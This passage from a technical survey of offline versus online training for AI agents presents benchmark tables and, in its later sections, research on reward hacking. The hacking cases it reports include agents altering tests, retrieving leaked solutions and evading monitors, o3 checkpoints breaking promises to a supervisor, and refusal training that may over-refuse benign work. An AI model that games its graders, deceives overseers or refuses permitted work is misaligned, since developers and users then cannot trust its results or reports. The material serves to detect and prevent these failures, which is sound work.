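| OffSeeker, fine-tuned | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker, after DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B, online | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |

DPO raised every score by 1.0 to 3.9 points, and the offline agent won on three of the six benchmarks. These results show that a good small research agent doesn't require online training, though online training might still have improved it. The same paper lists WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, at 28.3% on BrowseComp-ZH after supervised fine-tuning and 44.1% after online reinforcement learning. For DeepDive-9B, however, the online stage lowered the score on that benchmark from 15.7% to 15.1%.

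The paper reports zero search costs for OffSeeker, but this figure covers only the training itself. Collecting the 33,000 fine-tuning trajectories would have taken about 370,000 tool calls, since the tasks required roughly 11 per question. The team has released the data, so others who reuse it do avoid these search costs.

Yu and colleagues argue that EntroPO's offline training can beat online reinforcement learning for coding agents, because their best run scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.8% for DeepSWE, which was trained online. Both agents made 16 attempts at each task and submitted one. But EntroPO started from a coding model that already solved 37.7% of the tasks, and DeepSWE from a general model that solved 23%. EntroPO also learned from a teacher's trajectories, which DeepSWE did not.

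The two teams also used different selectors. With a single attempt, DeepSWE reached 42.2%, a gain of 19 points over its base model, and EntroPO gained 14. Selection then added about 17 points for DeepSWE and 8 for EntroPO, so the final difference of 1.6 points can't settle whether online or offline training is better. The 42.2% also depends on the set-up, since Bjarnason and colleagues measured 31.4% for the same model.

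### What each stage adds

A developer doesn't have to choose, because the methods can run one after another. *Tülu 3* established a sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and online RLVR in 2024. *Olmo 3* kept that order and tested what happens without some of the stages. These are scores for its 7-billion-parameter model, with the average taken over ten benchmarks:

| Stages | Average | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (instructions) |
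|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| All three | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO added 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 with it. RLVR added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 with it, so using both keeps most of each gain. DPO helped most with code, and RLVR helped most with following instructions, which its graders checked directly. Each row comes from one evaluation run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

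The DPO stage in *Olmo 3* differs from the one in the agent loop because its core pairs combine an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, without using a grader. Fine-tuning an earlier version of the model on only the chosen answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. The model had already seen better examples than the chosen answers, so it could learn only from the contrast within each pair. An agent that has finished imitating its own passing trajectories is in a similar position.

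Preference pairs can also introduce a behavior that later training stages do not remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR.

Extending the 32-billion-parameter model's online training from 750 to 2,300 updates further raised its score on AIME 2025, from 72.5% to 78.1%, and on IFBench, a harder test of following instructions, from 47.6% to 68.1%. But its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2% to 69.1%, the same as before DPO.

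Lanchantin and colleagues found a more severe case of a later training stage undoing an earlier one. Online DPO on maths and then on chat lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4% to 33.3%. Training in the reverse order gave a score of 54.7%, and mixing both kinds of task in one run gave 57.3%. A developer who wants an agent to keep an earlier skill should therefore include some of the earlier tasks in the later stage.

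DPO can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Ordinary DPO left the model less accurate than the fine-tuned version because a mechanism from earlier training was still spreading tokens evenly over the subnetworks. The main subnetwork changed for 54% of tokens with this mechanism on, and for 5% with it off. After the team switched it off, DPO improved the model's answers without harming its reasoning.

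### Choosing a starting point for online training

An earlier training stage can raise a model's score and still leave it a worse starting point for online reinforcement learning. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and a teacher corrects its next-token predictions. The two methods gave similar scores on tasks graded with rubrics. Online training then improved the distilled models much more than the fine-tuned ones, which collapsed more often. For two of the models, longer fine-tuning led to lower final scores. The fine-tuned models' predictions were much less varied, which probably left online training with too few different attempts to compare.

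That may be what went wrong in one of Together AI's experiments. The team fine-tuned four versions of Qwen3-32B on trajectories from Claude, then trained each online. None improved over 100 updates, and the team skipped fine-tuning for the final DeepSWE model. But the Marathoner model gained 19 points on SWE-bench Verified from online training after five epochs of fine-tuning on a teacher's trajectories, so fine-tuning on a teacher doesn't always prevent later gains from online training.

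Results also depend on the training tasks. Together AI also tried SWE-Gym and SWE-smith and saw little improvement, often because every attempt in a group failed. In SWE-Gym, tests that reject correct fixes could explain some of those failures.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, used DPO as the warm start for a large research agent that works on legal, tax and news questions. They began with the open model Qwen3.5-397B and ran two DPO stages, a broad one and one for agents. For the second, they saved the agent's situation at important decisions in earlier trajectories and had several models continue from each. They then built pairs in three ways:

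- For planning and research steps, they chose the stronger model's continuation over a weaker model's.
- Where the agent needed to look something up, they chose a continuation that called a search tool over one that answered straight away. Reports of the second kind typically cited seven invented web addresses.
- For summaries and final reports, they chose the continuation that a judge model found better supported by the sources, and dropped pairs whose scores were within 0.10 of each other.

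Working offline made better labels practical. The stronger model could consult an expert's marking guide while writing, and the judge could be one too expensive to run at every online update.

To test the warm start, they measured reward@k, which is pass@k extended to partial scores:

$$\text{reward@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_1, \ldots, r_k)\big].$$

After DPO, Thomson scored higher at every $k$ on four groups of tasks set aside from the online stage. A model that had only become more consistent would improve at $k = 1$ but not at large $k$, so this is good evidence that Thomson still produced varied, high-scoring attempts for online training to reinforce. Proving that the finished agent benefited would still require an online run without the DPO stages. The broad DPO stage also caused relative drops of 2.9% in coding and 3.3% in writing.

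Chen and colleagues also used saved situations in online training. The first online stage trained single steps from a separate set of these situations, and only the second ran whole trajectories. A team training a coding agent could do the same if it can restore its containers, which would let the agent practise step 41 without replaying the first 40.

### Repeated rounds of sampling and DPO

The result at $s = 100$ is encouraging for anyone who can't run containers continuously. At the batch size of 64 that Lanchantin and colleagues used for maths, the 4,093 pairs in *Agent-RLVR* would last 64 updates. Training a second round on new attempts would keep the data as fresh as in their best semi-online run.

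A developer could add training rounds without making more attempts in total, for example by making five attempts per task in each of three rounds instead of 16 at the start. The first round would yield fewer pairs from hard tasks, but the later rounds would reveal the mistakes the agent still makes after training. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile for coding agents is an open question. Song and colleagues' household agent got worse in later rounds, but every round reused the same expert trajectories. Using new attempts for both the preferred and rejected trajectories in each pair should help to avoid that.

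GRPO can also run in rounds. Cui and colleagues sample, score and store groups of workflows, train the model on them, and then use the new model to sample the next set. They train only on the groups whose scores vary most, using just the best and worst workflows in each. The method beat ScoreFlow, an earlier system trained with DPO, on all five of their maths, coding and question-answering benchmarks.

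Supervised fine-tuning can also be used between online runs. When the Limite model stopped improving in online training, Prignano and colleagues fine-tuned it briefly on problems from its weakest areas, then averaged the weights from before and after. They found that fine-tuning added abilities but disturbed what the model had learned online, and that averaging balanced the new abilities with the earlier learning. They made only 461 online updates in total, and the finished model scored 94% on AIME 2026.

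### Matching the method to the conditions

The choices below are for an agent whose grader is already sound. The advice on rounds relies on the single-reply experiments, so a small trial with the actual agent should come before applying it.

| Condition | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or unreliable environments | DPO in two or more rounds, with new attempts before each | A crash costs one attempt, and data up to 100 updates old did no harm in maths |
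| Low pass rate | Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's passes, then DPO or GRPO. For tasks that still never pass, check the tests and then try guidance, with a correction such as Off-Context GRPO if training is online | Neither DPO nor GRPO learns from a group in which every attempt fails |
| Small budget | Supervised fine-tuning, then one round of DPO on the agent's own attempts | Fine-tuning usually brings most of the gain, and DPO can reuse the stored failures |
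| Need for diversity, to pick the best of several attempts or to prepare for online training | A short fine-tuning stage, then a loss that rewards variety, such as EntroPO | Long fine-tuning and online training can both narrow the range of attempts. Pass@k shows this, but pass@1 doesn't |
| Fast environments and a large budget | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, then online GRPO | In *Olmo 3*, all three stages together beat any shorter sequence |

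## Reward hacking and unsafe actions that a passing grade hides

Even a sound test suite checks only the final code, but the model trains on the whole trajectory, including any shortcut the agent took on the way to passing.

### Innocent errors and illegitimate passes

A wrong patch can pass without any cheating. In the invoicing example, the agent might fix the German exports but not the French ones, which also use a decimal comma. If no test covers French accounts, the patch passes. About a quarter of the passing patches in the SWE-Gym audit were wrong, but the audit covered only the patches, not how the agent had arrived at them.

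Whether a pass counts as reward hacking depends on how the agent got it. Suppose the agent finds the maintainers' fix in a leftover copy of the project and pastes it in. The code is now correct, so no additional test would catch the problem, but the trajectory contains no debugging for the model to learn from. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team describes such cases as false positives at the level of behavior. They are probably worse to train on than innocent errors, because a model that learns to hunt for leaked fixes can try that on every task, whereas imitating the French-comma mistake teaches it only one incomplete fix.

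The usual channels are:

- **Leaked solutions.** The answer is within the agent's reach, for example in the project's later history or on the web page of the original pull request.
- **Altered tests.** The agent changes the tests, or the program that runs them, instead of fixing the code.
- **Code fitted to visible examples.** The program returns the right output for the cases shown in the task and for little else.

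Reward hacking isn't always easy to tell apart from legitimate problem-solving. Looking up an existing fix is sensible for a working programmer, but it defeats the purpose of training an agent, which will later face bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

### How often one coding agent took shortcuts

The Qwen Team had already deleted later commits from its projects' histories and cut off network access on tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then went through Qwen-Turbo's attempts at the training tasks, covering the commands, file accesses, test runs, network requests and edits. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed. The last two columns below follow from the first two:

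| Behavior | Share of attempts (%) | Pass rate (%) | Share of passes (%) | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 | 25.8 | 36.3 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1 | 56.6 | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8 | 56.4 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Altering the evaluation program | 8.3 | 41.5 | 5.7 | 12.1 |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0 | 61.7 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
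| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3 | 72.3 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Altering the tests | 3.7 | 47.3 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

These behaviors make a hack possible but don't prove that one occurred. Agents often have legitimate reasons to read a project's history. The rows can also overlap, since one attempt may show several behaviors. Five of the seven behaviors had below-average pass rates, which the team takes as a sign that its precautions had made hacking less effective. It could also mean that agents try shortcuts when a task is going badly. Retrieving a copy of the solution was the clear exception, with a pass rate 12 points above average.

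The team then added a monitor to its online training. The monitor checks each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request, and penalizes any match. Periodically, a reviewing agent reads a fresh sample of attempts, mostly ones that passed or set off the monitor, and any new trick that keeps recurring goes on the list. In the results below, an attempt that passes the tests is a hacked pass if it sets off the monitor and a clean pass if it doesn't.

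| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor (%) | Hacked passes, no monitor (%) | Clean passes, monitor (%) | Hacked passes, monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5 | 41.4 | 65.0 | 0.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7 | 23.8 | 66.3 | 0.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4 | 20.6 | 50.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 40.2 | 28.6 | 60.5 | 0.6 |

If we count every pass, the monitored model averaged 61.1% and the unmonitored model 68.8%. A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the unmonitored model, which got two in five of its passes by hacking. Late in the unmonitored run, clean passes dropped sharply even though the overall pass rate could stay high.

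The improvement is large, but the monitor that set the penalty also measured the result, so any hack it missed counts as a clean pass.

### Measuring hacks by planting them

Reviewing attempts afterwards relies on a person or a model to recognize a hack. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided that reliance by planting the shortcuts themselves. They attached a small file system to a set of text games and hid the answer in it, or left a bug in the game's source code. A program flags when a model opens the hidden file or exploits the bug. Across 12 models, 12.7% of the trajectories with a hidden answer and 34.8% of those with a planted bug contained a hack. The average was 17.2% when two further shortcuts for two-player games were included.

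Most models hacked more as the games got harder, and explicitly banning hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it. In runs of ten consecutive Wordle games, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again, which is a reason to discard the whole trajectory instead of masking only the step with the hack.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, moved the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. Each container has an extra folder with the reference solution and the hidden tests, and file watchers record any access to them. Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one hack:

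| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

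The general warning about unintended solutions is the most realistic condition, because a developer can give it before anyone has found a leak. It roughly halved hacking in four of the five agents, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more. In one run under the ban on reading the folder, GLM-5.2 executed the solution and test scripts, then reasoned that the instruction covered only reading them.

The rates without a warning measure access to the files, not deliberate cheating. The folder's README describes the files but doesn't forbid opening them, and any access counts as a hack whatever the agent does with the contents. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. But the watchers cover only the planted files, so an agent that found a different shortcut counts as honest.

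In half of the hacked runs with the general warning, the first hack came in the first quarter of the trajectory, so a reviewer who reads only the final edits will miss many of these first hacks. Hacking was more common on harder tasks.

No single benchmark gives a general hack rate, though. Roth and colleagues ran four of the five models on two other benchmarks. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions, but at most 2% on EvilGenie, another benchmark for coding agents.

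### Predicting when hacking will take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict reward hacking before an online training run starts. They prefer this to penalizing hacks during training, partly because a penalty can teach the model to disguise its hacks. They define the onset of hacking as the first update at which the model hacks in at least half of the sampled attempts.

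For each training problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. If $S_t$ holds these probabilities at step $t$ and $B_t$ is the batch of simulated attempts, the next state is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing habits. The term $\beta$ adds new ones, including habits that spread from one problem to another. Both come from fitting the simulator to a few real training runs.

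The simulator, based on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted the median onset of hacking for eight untried set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5%, presumably because the onset varies so much from run to run. Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real training, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later with these than with four standard orderings.

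A model that hacked more before training didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner. Starting with the easy problems and sampling more attempts per problem both made the onset earlier. The number of attempts should matter for offline data too, since a rare hack is more likely to turn up in 64 attempts than in 16.

The method in *SimHack* needs a known loophole, a detector for it, and reference runs on the same pool of problems. It was tested only with GRPO, two small Qwen models and programming exercises, so it can't yet predict what a large agent will do in a real repository.

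### Whether offline training is safer

Offline training lets the developer inspect every trajectory before it affects the model, and recheck them all with a better detector if someone discovers a new hack. In online training, a hack the model finds at one update already shapes its attempts at the next.

However, if a hack gets through inspection, supervised fine-tuning trains the agent to imitate it, and DPO then uses it as a chosen trajectory. Suppose the agent passes a task honestly 18% of the time, passes by hacking 2% of the time and fails otherwise. With a reward of 1 for any pass and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal DPO policy passes almost every time, still with nine honest passes for each hack. The hack rate therefore rises from 2% to about 10%, even though the loss doesn't favor hacks over honest passes. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, but it pushes the hack rate in the same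 direction.

Hard tasks are the most exposed. If the agent passes honestly with probability $p$ and by hacking with probability $h$, the share of hacks among its passes is

$$\frac{h}{p+h}.$$

With $h = 2\%$, hacks make up one in 26 passes on a task the agent solves honestly half the time, half of the passes on a task with $p = 2\%$, and every pass on a task it can't solve honestly. Several methods meant to improve the data increase the overall share of hacks, including extra sampling on hard tasks, a limit on passes per task, and leaving out tasks that the agent always solves, because each gives more weight to the tasks where a pass is least trustworthy.

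The figures from *The Verification Horizon* suggest that DPO would tend to encourage some shortcuts and discourage others. Retrieving a copy of the solution appeared in 5.2% of passes and 3.0% of failures, so preference pairs would tend to encourage it. Fitting code to visible tests was more common in failures, so DPO would tend to discourage it, although fine-tuning on the passes would still train the model to imitate it. This is a rough guide, because DPO pairs match attempts at the same task and these percentages pool all tasks.

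None of these studies trained the same model both offline and online and compared how often each version hacked afterwards. The case for offline training therefore depends on being able to inspect the data before training, and a developer who skips the inspection loses most of the benefit. Repeated rounds of data collection and training also weaken the advantage, because a model that has learned a hack in the first round will produce more of it in the second.

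### Effects beyond the training tasks

Hacking may also change how a model behaves on other tasks. Most of the evidence comes from online training, so the effects of a round of offline training may differ in size.

In Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training, according to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They attribute this to models treating the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. They add that inoculation prompting, which is related to the prompt swaps described earlier, can partly prevent the effect.

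To test whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards, researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

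The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents favored task completion and 24% when they favored honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended much more on what it thought the grader would reward. In a separate test of the open model gpt-oss-120b, a version trained to hack shifted its behavior towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

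In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after its RLVR stage and didn't find the effect. This doesn't refute the o3 result, because Olmo 3 is a different model with a different training recipe, but it shows that RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking could spread during training because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, working out what the grader rewards scores well in many environments, whereas a trick for one test suite helps only there. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of this idea, in which reward-seeking can become dominant if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training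 pressures that make a trait more common.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the prevalence of a behavior after supervised fine-tuning helped predict its later course, but that reinforcement learning could change that prevalence dramatically. The prediction improved when it also accounted for how much the reward favored the behavior. If a developer follows offline training with an online stage, a hack that was rare could therefore become common if it earns more reward than honest work.

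### Harmful actions on the way to a correct result

An agent can also complete its task honestly and do damage along the way, for example by typing a password into a fake login page or obeying an instruction planted in a document. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied this in agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots. They took tasks with working graders and added an avoidable hazard to each, leaving the user's goal unchanged. The combined reward is

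$$r(\tau) = r_c(\tau) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[(s_t, a_t) \notin \mathcal{H}\big],$$

where $r_c$ is the usual score for the final state and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of forbidden events. One forbidden event at any step makes the reward 0. The check has to run at every step, because an agent can trigger a hazard, undo the visible effects and finish in the same state as an agent that avoided it.

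Qwen3.5-9B was fine-tuned on three kinds of trajectory: 2,199 ordinary successes, 460 successes that avoided a hazard, and 81 refusals. The first score column gives the success rate on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks. The second gives the share of attacks avoided on OS-BLIND, where benign requests lead into risky situations.

| Training | Tasks completed (%) | Attacks avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|
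| None | 41.8 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary successes | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary successes and hazard avoidance | 53.2 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary successes and refusals | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| All three | 49.7 | 66.3 |
| All three, then online training | 54.2 | 64.3 |

Training on ordinary successes made the agent better at its job but left it almost as vulnerable as before. This agrees with the results of Policy-Verified Self-Training, where the agent learned to avoid the unwanted behavior only after the pairs included it.

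The 81 refusals account for most of the safety gain, but the agent may be refusing work it could have done safely. The requests in OS-BLIND are benign, and the benchmark counts an attack as avoided whether the agent finished the task safely, refused it or failed. The agent hadn't become unwilling in general, because it still completed more ordinary tasks than the untrained model. But when Kang and colleagues replaced the hazard-avoidance trajectories with more refusals, completion fell to 43.2% and the agent avoided about as many attacks as before.

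The final online stage rewarded only task completion, yet it reduced attack avoidance by just two points. Safe behavior learned by imitation can evidently survive some later training that doesn't reward it, though it might fade over a longer run.

### Inspecting a trajectory set

A developer can carry out most of the following checks before the first weight update:

1. **Close the known leaks before sampling.** Besides clearing the project's later history, allow only the network access a task needs, and keep the hidden tests and grading program out of the agent's reach. Tell the agent not to look for solutions or tests, and leave that instruction out of the training prompt, as the prompt-swap experiments suggest.
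2. **Plant decoys in a small share of containers.** Put a reference solution where the agent could find it, record any access, and keep these attempts out of the training data. They show how readily the agent uses a leak, which ordinary passes can't.
3. **Search the full log of every passing attempt.** Cover commands, file accesses, network requests, project-history operations and edits. For agents that use accounts or handle private data, check each action against a list of forbidden events as well.
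4. **Read the riskiest passes first.** These include passes on tasks the agent rarely solves, patches almost identical to the reference fix, and attempts that passed after very little investigation. A model can review all the passes, but a person should also read a random sample. If 5% of passes contain a hack, a random sample of about 60 has a 95% chance of including one. At 1%, it takes about 300.
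5. **Rerun suspicious patches in a clean container.** Apply only the changes to the program itself, restore the original tests, and try inputs that the agent never saw. This exposes altered tests and code fitted to examples. It can't expose a copied solution, which is correct code, so that evidence has to come from the log.
6. **Compare the chosen and rejected sides.** Count each shortcut and each forbidden action on both. A behavior that appears more often on the chosen side is one that DPO will tend to encourage, even if it is rare.
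7. **Remove confirmed hacks from the passing set.** A hacked attempt can serve as the rejected example if an honest pass on the same task is available. Keep at least one detector out of data selection, so that it can measure whether the agent stopped hacking or only stopped using the methods the other detectors recognize.
8. **Repeat the inspection after each round.** Run the new model on fresh decoy tasks, read a new sample of its passes, and add any new shortcut to the search before collecting more training data.
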